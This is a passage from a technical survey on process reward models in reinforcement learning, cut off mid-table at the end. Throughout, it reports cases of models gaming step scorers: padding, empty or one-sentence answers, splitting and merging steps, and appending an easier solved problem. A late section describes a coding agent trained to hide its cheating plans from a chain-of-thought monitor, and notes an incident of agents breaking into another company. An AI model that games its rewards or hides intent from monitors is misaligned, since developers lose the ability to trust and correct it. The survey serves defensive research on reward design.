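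*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of failure with a different PRM. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Its only reward was the lowest score that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to any step. Within 100 training steps, the model was answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This earned the maximum reward of 1.0 without solving any of the problems. The lowest score stays high because the sentence contains no error and no other step lowers it.

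### Long answers that the verifier accepted

An outcome reward can also reinforce repetition. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the minimum and 10% outcome rewards, but doubled the PRM rewards. For 360 steps, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the correct ones, and training continued normally. At step 361, the model produced some long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the correct answer. The verifier accepted them because it compared only the final answer with the correct one. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed.

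This took fewer than five updates of the model. Once the repetitive solutions earned the outcome reward, training made repetition more likely, and the PRM's scores did not counteract this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the PRM's training data contained no such patterns.

They tried to prevent the collapse by treating highly repetitive correct solutions as wrong. A program checked each solution for recurring stretches of text. The model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program did not recognize, and training still collapsed. A developer can at least notice the problem early by measuring the length and repetition of correct and wrong answers separately. In this run, an average over all answers would have hidden the change, because wrong answers were already long and repetitive before step 361.

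### A later test of the 10% mixture

*Stop Summation* recommends adding a few outcome rewards to prevent the exploits. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a less favourable result from the same code. The researchers trained the same three models, each with three random seeds, using the minimum step score and another PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. All three models ended up reward hacking, even with outcome rewards on 10% of the problems.

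After the collapse, the models produced empty or extremely short answers, and the PRM still gave these a reward of about 0.65. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the collapse came earlier with outcome rewards than without them. The researchers weighted the PRM and outcome rewards equally and suggest that other weights or a larger share of outcome rewards might work better. Their PRM also had a different base model from PURE's, so this was not an exact replication of the recipe.

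They compared this PRM with one they had trained without human labels, using another language model's judgements of which step in a solution was the first wrong one. With the second PRM, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed all 532 training steps without visible reward hacking, even without an outcome reward.

Qwen2.5-7B still learned to exploit it after about 100 training steps. The model wrote a correct first sentence and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, it split the equation into two cases and solved neither, and the PRM scored this 0.99.

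The researchers then trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised learning, but with step labels from the second one. Qwen2.5-7B stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote the complete solution as one long step. The researchers conclude that the labels mainly determine which exploit appears. A limit on the total can stop a model from gaining reward by adding steps, but it does not correct a high score for an incomplete solution.

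### What carries over to agents

The arithmetic of the total also applies to agents, with each tool call as a step. Clip, Delta and the minimum remove most or all of the gain from extra calls, whatever those calls contain. An agent that makes one harmless call and then submits is the counterpart of the empty answer. The accuracy figures and the number of training steps before a collapse do not carry over to agents, because they depend on the model, the PRM and the task.

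Step boundaries also differ. An agent's software usually treats each tool call as a step, so the agent can't merge ten calls into one step by leaving out blank lines. But it can still put ten commands into one script, which the PRM gives a single score.

The minimum is harder to justify for agents because they can recover from mistakes. In a mathematical proof, one false step can make everything after it worthless. A coding agent may make a bad edit, see a test fail and repair the damage. If the bad edit scores 0.2 and every other step scores 0.9, the minimum is 0.2 whether or not the agent repairs the damage. Every step up to the bad edit gets a return of 0.2 from the PRM, and the repair gets 0. An outcome reward still distinguishes success from failure, but the step scores do not reward recovery.

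Clip has a related problem on long tasks. If each exploratory call scores 0.1 below the threshold, 40 calls reduce the total reward by 4 points, almost as much as the 5 points that Gao and colleagues gave for a correct answer. An agent might then stop exploring too soon. When comparing returns, the designer should therefore include successful rollouts that needed many attempts and rollouts that give up immediately.

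There appears to be no published test of Clip, Delta or PURE's minimum on agents with tools, but developers of such agents use related rules. *PiCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, adds a step penalty because simply summing the step rewards may cause reward hacking. *SCI-PRM* (2026), a PRM for scientific reasoning with tools, also subtracts a fixed amount per step from the sum of its scores when it ranks finished rollouts. Gao and colleagues found in mathematics that training can still favour repetition despite such a penalty, so the designer needs to compare the penalty with the scores of pointless calls.

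*TRACE* (2026), a method for agents on long tasks, instead rewards changes in an estimate of the rollout's value, much as potential-based shaping rewards changes in the potential. It also credits each step with some of the change over the next few turns, because a search may only find a link to the page the agent needs, and the estimate rises when the agent opens that page.

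## Learned step scores: other exploits, and updating the scorer during training

A cap on the total reward stops a model from earning more just by writing more, but the model can still earn the full amount for work the scorer misjudges. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exploits in mathematical reasoning, all against a scorer that stayed fixed during training.

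Their scorer is a language model that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They built its training data without human labels or correct answers. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model checked each solution 16 times. A majority vote decided whether each step counted as correct. The vote matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 hand-labelled steps, compared with 76% for a single check. They then used the 14-billion-parameter scorer to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

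### An extra problem that earned a perfect score

In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the scorer's final verdict is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The model learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different one that it could solve. In one sample, the problem was to find how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and boxed the result. The scorer judged the response as a whole and gave it 1.0.

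The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on separate tests fell to nearly zero. A scorer trained to give only the final verdict lasted until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly, so step-by-step checking gave no protection here.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this with three format rules. A response gets 0 unless it contains exactly one answer section and exactly one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. The rules do not check that the boxed answer is for the question asked, but accuracy rose after they were added, so the model apparently did not get around them.

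An agent could do something similar by ending its report with an easy subtask it completed well. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the scorer only the files the task asked for.

### Splitting steps and merging them

The researchers also tried a reward that uses the step verdicts directly. For a solution with n steps, of which the scorer accepts k, the reward is

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where y is 1 if the final verdict is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the scorer rejects two. The model can add 20 trivial steps without repairing either, or put everything into a single step.

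| Solution | Steps accepted | Share | Reward if the final verdict is "no" | Reward if it is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| With 20 trivial steps | 28 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Merged into one step | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Group normalization turns the small gain from splitting into a large advantage. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem. If the scorer rejects all 16, and 15 of them earn 0.32 while a padded one earns 0.37, the padded solution gets an advantage of +3.87. The only accepted solution in a group of 16 would get the same advantage if the reward were the final verdict alone.

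With this reward, the model learned to split its steps into smaller ones. At training step 80 it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and at training step 270 it used 39 to reach the same correct answer. The additional steps included "This simplifies to b + 7." This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four designs the researchers compared.

Merging earns more than splitting in the table, but it is riskier, because the score drops to 0 of 1 if the scorer rejects the merged step. The model did learn to merge under another design, which gives each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. Under that design, the three solutions in the table would earn step totals of 0.60, 0.87 and 1.00. The researchers attribute the merging to the division by step count, since a single accepted step earns 1 while each step of a ten-step solution earns at most 0.1.

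The baseline makes this worse. The trainer subtracts the mean reward of all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one single-step solution and one ten-step solution, and the scorer accepts every step. The 11 steps have a mean reward of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The single step gets +3.16. Each of the ten steps falls slightly below the mean, and the first step gets −3.16 because its total includes the shortfalls of all the later steps. The trainer therefore favours the single-step solution, although both are equally good. PURE's first baseline favoured single-step solutions for the same reason.

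A third design keeps a step's advantage only when the scorer's label for the step matches the sign of the solution's advantage. Without a penalty on steps, solutions also kept getting longer under this design. The scorer missed more errors as solutions grew, so it marked few steps as wrong and this filter had little effect.

### How the constrained reward compared with correct answers

*ScalePRM* gets its main result using the simple yes-or-no reward with the three format rules. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The first column is based on one answer per problem, generated by always choosing the most probable token. The second is calculated from the published averages over 16 random samples per problem.

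| Reward | Most probable answer (%) | Random samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Correct answers | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Scorer without written explanations | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Scorer that explains each verdict | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The scorer that explains its verdicts beat ground-truth reward by about 3.5 points in both columns, so the gain is not due to luck with single answers. However, the scorer learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may be knowledge transferred from that model to the smaller one. The result is also weak evidence about step rewards, because this reward uses only the final verdict.

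### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Step scores are especially risky when they can outweigh the outcome. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured this in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (2026), using VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many subjects. Each line of reasoning is labeled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. The formulas imply that a correct answer adds 1, so a solution with 20 good lines and a wrong answer earns 20, while a solution with five good lines and a correct answer earns 6.

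For each question, the researchers found the highest return among the solutions, then checked whether correct solutions reached it and wrong ones stayed below it. The table gives percentages of all solutions.

| Step reward | Correct, highest return | Correct, lower return | Wrong, highest return | Wrong, lower return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
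| GRM or ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With the original labels, 30% of the solutions with the highest return were wrong. The 44.8% figure overstates the danger because it includes correct solutions that received a lower return than longer correct ones.

Delta, the rule from Gao and colleagues that rewards each step with the difference between neighbouring scores, did not fully solve the problem. Its step rewards add up to the score of the first line, so a wrong answer with a good first line can earn more than a correct answer with a poor one. For example, if a good first line scores 1, a poor one scores −1, and a correct answer adds 1, the wrong answer earns 1 and the correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0. This could not happen under the settings Gao and colleagues used, where scores ranged from 0 to 1 and a correct answer added 5.

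Forbes and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, a form of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's average step reward from every step. Labels of +1, +1, −1 and +1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero. The total then depends only on the outcome, and the step labels just distribute credit within the solution. The second remedy, ADOPS, adjusts the step rewards only as much as needed to keep every correct solution above every wrong one.

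Both remedies preserve the ranking by design, provided the verifier recognizes correct answers. But the researchers analysed recorded solutions and did not train a model, so they do not show that either remedy improves accuracy. GRM has no effect if the trainer uses only each solution's total reward, and the same is true of potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero.

### Correcting a scorer's internal biases

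Another approach is to correct the scorer. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a PRM that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They argue that PRMs learn to reward features such as typical phrases or step length because annotators tended to give higher marks to steps that had them.

They look for these features inside the PRM with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They label a step as hacked if it is wrong but scores high, then look for features whose activity differs strongly between hacked and other steps. To score a new step, they set each suspect feature to a range of typical values, run the rest of the PRM for each value, and average the scores, weighted by how common each value is. The score no longer depends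 on how strongly the step itself activates the feature.

Song and colleagues tested the correction on a search procedure that keeps the four best partial solutions at each point. Across six combinations of models and PRMs, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The correction lowered the scores of hacked steps by only about 0.04 on average, so a step like the one above would typically still score over 0.9. Even a reduction that small can change which candidate the search selects. They did not test the correction in reinforcement learning, which is a harder test because the model can learn to exploit features that the correction does not cover.

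### Why a fixed scorer gets worse during training

A scorer can become less accurate during training without changing. Suppose it scores every rollout correctly except those that use one trick, which appears in one rollout out of 1,000. Its error rate is 0.1%, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the trick. If the trick earns more reward than honest work and each update multiplies its odds by 1.5, then after 17 updates about half of all rollouts use it, and the scorer's error rate is about 50%.

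Retraining on new rollouts can correct this, but labelling every step of them takes a lot of resources. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that a common automatic method, which samples several continuations from each step, takes about ten times as many rollouts as sampling complete solutions. Their method, PRIME, doesn't use step labels.

### How PRIME updates its scorer

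PRIME's scorer is itself a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for token y_t, given the tokens y_{<t} before it, is

r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | y_{<t}) / π_ref(y_t | y_{<t})]

Here π_φ is the probability the scorer assigns to the token, π_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and β is 0.05. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is −0.035. The formula comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also found that adding step labels to the training data did not improve this kind of scorer.

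The token rewards add up to a total, r(y), for the whole solution. The scorer's estimate of the chance that the solution is correct is σ(r(y)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}). A total of 0 means 50%, and a total of 0.4 means about 60%. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A verifier checks the results, and the trainer drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
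3. The scorer calculates a reward for every token.
4. The trainer updates the scorer on the same solutions, using their outcomes as labels.
5. The trainer combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and updates the policy.

The fourth step minimizes the cross-entropy loss

L = −[o log σ(r(y)) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(r(y)))]

where o is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The update raises the scorer's probabilities for tokens in correct solutions and lowers them for tokens in wrong ones. Roughly speaking, tokens that are equally common in both stay near zero, and tokens that are typical of one kind gain or lose reward. The scorer thus learns step credit from outcomes alone. Since it scores tokens, there are also no step boundaries for the policy to move.

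The token rewards work like potential-based shaping, with the running total as the potential. But PRIME doesn't subtract the final potential, so the policy is rewarded for any text that raises the scorer's estimate of success, whether or not the answer is correct. PRIME relies on updating the scorer during training to keep that estimate accurate.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME compares each solution with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Small differences in score therefore do not grow as they did with *ScalePRM*'s step average.

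### Updated and fixed scorers compared

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems. The model averaged 28.8% on seven tests before reinforcement learning. After 240 training steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome reward alone.

To test whether the updates matter, they compared three scorers. One was the copy of the starting policy, updated during training. The other two started as EurusPRM, which they had already trained on 500,000 additional examples. They updated one of these during training and kept the other fixed. At intervals, they paired correct and wrong solutions from the current policy and measured how often each scorer preferred the correct one.

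The fixed scorer began with high accuracy and gradually got worse, while the accuracy of both updated scorers rose. The policy also did better with the updated EurusPRM than with the fixed one. The best policy came from the scorer that had started as a copy, with no extra training. The researchers suspect that this scorer suited the policy's own writing better.

This is good evidence that updating keeps a scorer accurate. It is weaker evidence for the claim that PRIME fundamentally mitigates reward hacking, because every run also included an outcome reward, and the comparison did not count exploits such as padding.

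### Updating scorers for search agents

Agents can use the same kind of scorer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the formula to an agent's whole action instead of a single token, and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. Its scorer learns from pairs of rollouts of the same task. The probability that it ranks rollout 1 above rollout 2 is σ(S₁ − S₂), where S₁ and S₂ are the rollouts' total step rewards.

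*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates a scorer that also explains its scores. The agent answers questions that require several facts. At each step, it either searches a small set of passages or gives its final answer. A second model of the same size writes three criteria for the step, such as whether the search targets the right person, and rates the step on each from −1 to 1. The step score s_t is the average of the three ratings.

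After each batch of rollouts, the trainer updates the scorer to reduce

(Σ s_t − R)²

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three steps score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in a successful rollout, the sum is 0.8 and the loss is 0.04. This also limits the gain from padding, since a well-fitted scorer has to divide a total of 1 among all the steps of a successful rollout, however many there are. But the loss does not determine how to divide it. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 fit as well as 1, −1 and 1, although the second set penalizes the middle step.

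The scorer could also reduce the loss by writing meaningless criteria that happen to produce the right scores. Tian and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the scorer's criteria drift too far from the wording it learned before reinforcement learning. For the first few epochs, the agent trains on outcomes alone, which gives the scorer time to adapt. After that, the agent trains only on the step scores, so a correct answer affects its training only through the scorer.

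The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. For outcome reward, it gives the result of the better of two methods. AgentPRM is a process reward model that stays fixed during reinforcement learning.

| Question set and base model | Outcome reward | AgentPRM, fixed | ARCO, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 38.6 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 | 29.4 | 36.4 |
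| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.2 | 49.6 | 59.6 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| MuSiQue, Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 | 16.6 | 21.6 |

The fixed scorer did worse than outcome reward in all six cases, and ARCO did better in all six. However, ARCO's lead over outcome reward is only 1.4 to 2.8 points, and each score comes from 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. AgentPRM also calculates its scores differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating.

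Changing the criteria from step to step seemed to help. When the researchers used the same three criteria for every step, the exact-match score on HotpotQA fell by 4.8 points with Qwen3-4B and by 1.4 with Llama-3.2-3B. With both models, these fixed criteria did slightly worse than no written criteria.

### Replacing the criteria but not the judge

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the criteria for judging a search agent but leaves the judge's weights unchanged. For each question, an external language model compares the best rollout with the worst and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria about search behaviour. *ARBOR* keeps a draft only if its scores differ between rollouts and correlate with answer quality. The language model regularly combines the kept drafts into criteria that apply to all questions.

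Two general criteria are active at a time. For each, a judge compares pairs of rollouts, and a rollout scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The trainer averages each rollout's scores, subtracts the group mean, multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward. It drops a criterion that repeatedly fails to distinguish between rollouts, or one whose scores, measured over its whole period of use, no longer correlate well enough with answer quality.

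The correlation test can catch gaming, because the correlation falls if agents learn to satisfy a criterion without finding better answers. But the test covers the criterion's whole history, so a strong correlation in earlier batches can hide a recent decline. To avoid this, a designer could calculate the correlation over recent batches only.

The test also cannot help where ARBOR's scores have the most influence, which is in groups where all rollouts had the same outcome. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the criteria created reward differences in up to 42% of these groups. When every rollout in a group fails, there is no correct answer to show whether a higher score means better work.

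An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARBOR averaged 61.1% accuracy on four question sets, as judged by a language model, compared with 56.9% for the best run without the criteria. The exact-match rate rose less, from 47.1% to 48.9%. The exact-match gain is the safer estimate because a language-model judge also supplied part of the training reward.

### What updating costs

A training step with PRIME took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds with outcome reward alone. The increase came almost entirely from updating the scorer, which took 151 seconds. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, so it took about half as long overall.

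ARCO has to run a second model that writes and scores criteria for every step of every rollout. ARBOR has to call an external judge. Comparing every pair among eight rollouts would take 28 calls per criterion, so ARBOR compares only some pairs, which keeps the number of calls proportional to the number of rollouts. The survey by Liu and colleagues also lists long-term maintenance as a drawback of reward models. Cui and colleagues note that DeepSeek kept PRMs out of its large-scale training for similar reasons.

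### What updating cannot repair

An updated scorer can be no more reliable than its outcome labels. Suppose honest solutions pass the verifier 30% of the time, and a trick that exploits a flaw in the verifier passes 99% of the time. A perfectly fitted PRIME scorer gives the honest solutions a total of log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and the trick log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. The update adds a large step reward to an exploit that the outcome reward already favours. The repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted in the PURE experiments would have trained such a scorer to reward repetition.

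Even accurate outcomes do not identify which steps caused the success. A coding agent that fixes a bug early may use its remaining steps to rerun its tests, while an agent that fails may still be editing when time runs out. Late test runs then correlate with success, and the scorer may learn to reward them. If the agent instead runs the same useless command in every rollout, successful or not, the outcomes provide no signal for penalizing it. A designer can check for both problems by repeating the padding test of Gao and colleagues with the updated scorer.

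Another gap is that PRIME learns nothing from tasks on which every rollout fails, because it drops problems that are far too hard for the current policy. Those tasks were the original reason for step rewards.

If the policy produces the labels used to update the scorer, the updates can reinforce the policy's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that treats the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. When that answer is wrong, training makes it more likely. At first the model improved about as fast as with ground-truth reward, but after 150 steps it collapsed because it had learned to earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

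## Whether to use a learned step scorer: developers' reasons

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, made the best-known decision against learned step scores. It trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, with reinforcement learning, and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) why it had given up on PRMs.

R1-Zero's reward came from two equally weighted rules. One checked the answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running a program on test cases. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used no learned reward model for steps or final answers.

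### DeepSeek's objections to PRMs

In a discussion of its unsuccessful attempts, DeepSeek raises these objections:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may not be good enough, and labelling by people does not scale.
- A PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. Retraining it takes more computing resources and complicates the whole training process.

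DeepSeek concludes that a PRM is good at ranking finished responses or guiding a search, but that its advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning are small compared with the extra computation it requires. DeepSeek adds that its own failures with PRMs do not prove the approach unworkable.

DeepSeek first published these objections in January 2025 and repeated them almost word for word in a longer version of the paper. Neither version supports them with figures, such as the accuracy with and without a PRM or the number of training steps before hacking began. To support the word "inevitably", the passage cites a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of reward models that score whole responses, not steps.

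The longer version does plot one case of reward hacking, but with a different kind of scorer. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses to general questions. The reward model scored only the final summary that R1 writes after its reasoning. As the reward rose during training, performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. DeepSeek found that longer use of such preference rewards may lead to hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. The case supports the claim that a model can exploit a learned scorer, but it does not show that step scores are worse than other learned scores.

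### How well the objections hold up

Defining a step is hard in mathematics, where models have gamed PRMs by merging and splitting steps. This matters less for agents, whose tool calls are natural steps, and for scorers that rate single tokens, such as PRIME's.

The objection about judging steps has weakened. The scorer that Rahman and colleagues trained on automatic labels produced better results than ground-truth reward, so such labels can be good enough in mathematics, where a reader can often check a line from the lines before it. An agent's search is harder to label because its value may not be clear until several turns later.

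Researchers who build PRMs accept some of these criticisms. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* lists limitations of scorers that rely on hand-written criteria: they often need reference answers, they tend to generalize poorly, and models can hack them.

"Inevitably" overstates what the published experiments show, but those experiments were short. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 solutions per step. The two Qwen2.5-Math models that trained against a PRM alone without visible hacking completed 532 steps, about a twentieth as many. Step counts are not strictly comparable between runs with different models and settings, but a scorer that shows no visible hacking over a few hundred steps may still be hacked in a run as long as DeepSeek's.

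Retraining the step scorer looks manageable, at least for small models, since PRIME saved more time than its updates added. The updates made each PRIME training step 28% longer. The same increase would add about 28,000 GPU-hours to R1-Zero's original 101,000, before any saving from faster learning. Nobody has shown that PRIME's saving would carry over to a model the size of R1-Zero, which is about a hundred times as large as PRIME's.

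### The case for a purely binary reward

In *MUA-RL* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, object to a different kind of step reward. They trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and look up or change records in a database.

Zhao and colleagues note that other developers of such agents reward correct formatting, matching tool or parameter names, or the share of tool calls that run. Their own reward is 1 if the agent completes the task in accordance with its instructions and 0 otherwise. They say this lets the agent take any route through the conversation and prevents it from earning reward for format or call syntax alone. They also argue that complex rewards may discourage the agent from trial and error.

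The point about syntax follows from the rule itself, since a program made only of comments, like those in the DeepEyesV2 experiment, would earn nothing unless the task was also done. But the reward is only as reliable as the final check. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing would pass a check of the database alone.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a binary reward can be too strict to learn from. Their training tasks come from TAU1-Bench, a set of simulated retail and airline requests. The benchmark's original reward was 0 if the agent didn't tell the user certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. The researchers dropped this requirement because it kept the model from learning to call tools correctly. More attempts now count as successes, but an agent can earn full reward without telling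 the user what they wanted to know.

Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on about 2,000 example conversations that human experts and DeepSeek-R1 had checked. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, later scored 67.3 on the retail tasks of a successor test, TAU2-Bench, and 28.3 on its telecom tasks, a field absent from the reinforcement learning data. They compare these scores with other models' scores, so the results do not isolate the binary reward's contribution.

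### What a learned scorer can add

Both developers started from models that already succeeded fairly often, or made sure that they did. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions per question. If each solution had a 15.6% chance of being correct, all 16 would be wrong for only about 7% of questions. If the chance of success were 1%, as it may be for an agent on long tasks, all 16 attempts would fail on 85% of tasks.

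DeepSeek's early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models became repetitive as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. Small models can have some success, however. In a different experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B for about 10,000 updates, and it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. A developer who cannot afford a much larger model has a stronger reason to look for ways to give reward during the task.

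PRMs can also help when verified answers are scarce. In *Logs of PURE*, Cheng and colleagues compared runs from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while varying the number of problems with a known answer. The last column leaves out AMC23, the small test that accounts for much of PURE's best result.

| Reward | Problems | Known answers | Average of five tests | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
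| Outcome only | 8,000 | 8,000 | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| PRM and outcome | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50.9 | 45.6 |
| PRM and outcome | 8,000 | 800 | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| PRM and outcome | 8,000 | 80 | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| PRM and outcome | 80,000 | 8,000 | 49.4 | 44.9 |

On the four tests other than AMC23, the model trained with the PRM and only 80 known answers came within 1.3 points of the model trained with outcome reward on all 8,000, so the PRM made up for most of the missing answers. When every problem had a known answer, adding the PRM raised the score on those tests by only 0.2 points. DeepSeek worked on problems that a program could verify, so it had less to gain from a PRM than a developer with few such problems. These scores come from single runs, and differences of a point may be chance.

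When all answers were known, PRIME still clearly beat outcome reward and ARCO narrowly beat it, but Gao and colleagues found almost no gain. PRMs therefore sometimes help, but these results do not justify expecting a large gain.

DeepSeek's remark about ranking suggests that using the scorer only to choose among rollouts is less risky than training on its scores. If a trick that fools the scorer appears in one rollout out of 1,000, a developer who keeps the best of eight rollouts will encounter it in about 0.8% of selections. Repeating the selection doesn't raise this rate, but training the model on the same scores does.

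### Keeping graders away from private reasoning

Another reason not to use some step scorers is that they may make cheating harder to detect. Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an agent plans to cheat, the plan often appears there, where a person or another model can find it. A reward that penalizes writing such plans may teach the agent not to write them down.

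Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. A grader reads the agent's reasoning and subtracts 1 if the agent writes that it intends to cheat.

| Behaviour | Expected reward without the penalty | Expected reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
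| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

If developers penalize an agent for reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat, it earns the most reward by cheating without revealing the plan. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI applied this penalty to a coding agent, and after enough training it hid its intent and still cheated at a significant rate. Training without the penalty also favours cheating, but the agent gains nothing by hiding its plan, so a monitor can still find it and the developer can repair the tests.

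OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for its own training now include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend tuning graders to penalize models that try to exploit the test environment. The penalty then depends on what the model did, so the model cannot avoid it by hiding its plan.

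The rule is easy to break by accident. After releasing some models, OpenAI discovered that graders had read the models' reasoning during part of training. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says that the accidental grading was limited, that the company has fixed the affected rewards, and that it found no clear evidence that the models became harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety organization Redwood Research, examines the evidence and mostly agrees with the analysis.

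The harm appeared in an experiment that deliberately penalized revealing thoughts, but did not clearly appear after limited accidental grading. How much grading is too much remains unclear, so the rule is a precaution. Its value depends on how much the developer relies on monitoring. OpenAI relies on it heavily. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It began to require more safeguards after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, which showed that isolating the models was not enough.

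Outcome reward by itself seems to do less damage. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception, and concludes that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce this meaningfully on average. On certain tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, however, the reasoning became shorter during training and monitoring became less accurate. These results come from the two training runs that produced o3 and GPT-5.1, which are older than OpenAI's current models.

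PRMs for mathematics score the chain of thought, so applying one to an agent's private reasoning breaks OpenAI's rule. A PRM that rewards valid algebra doesn't check for bad intentions, and there is no direct evidence that it teaches concealment, but it still rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader. The consistency score in S1-VL, which judged whether the model's reasoning supported its answer, does the same. A step scorer for agents doesn't need the private reasoning, because it can score the tool calls, their results and the changed files instead.

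DeepSeek's helpfulness scorer read only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but its harmlessness scorer read the reasoning too. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, this reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

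### Which objections apply to other step rewards

Many of the arguments against PRMs do not apply to a program that checks the state of the work, such as the progress scorer in TEV-GYM. The table compares it with a PRM and with a simple reward for each valid tool call.

| Objection | PRM | Reward for each valid call | Progress check on the files |
|---|---|---|---|
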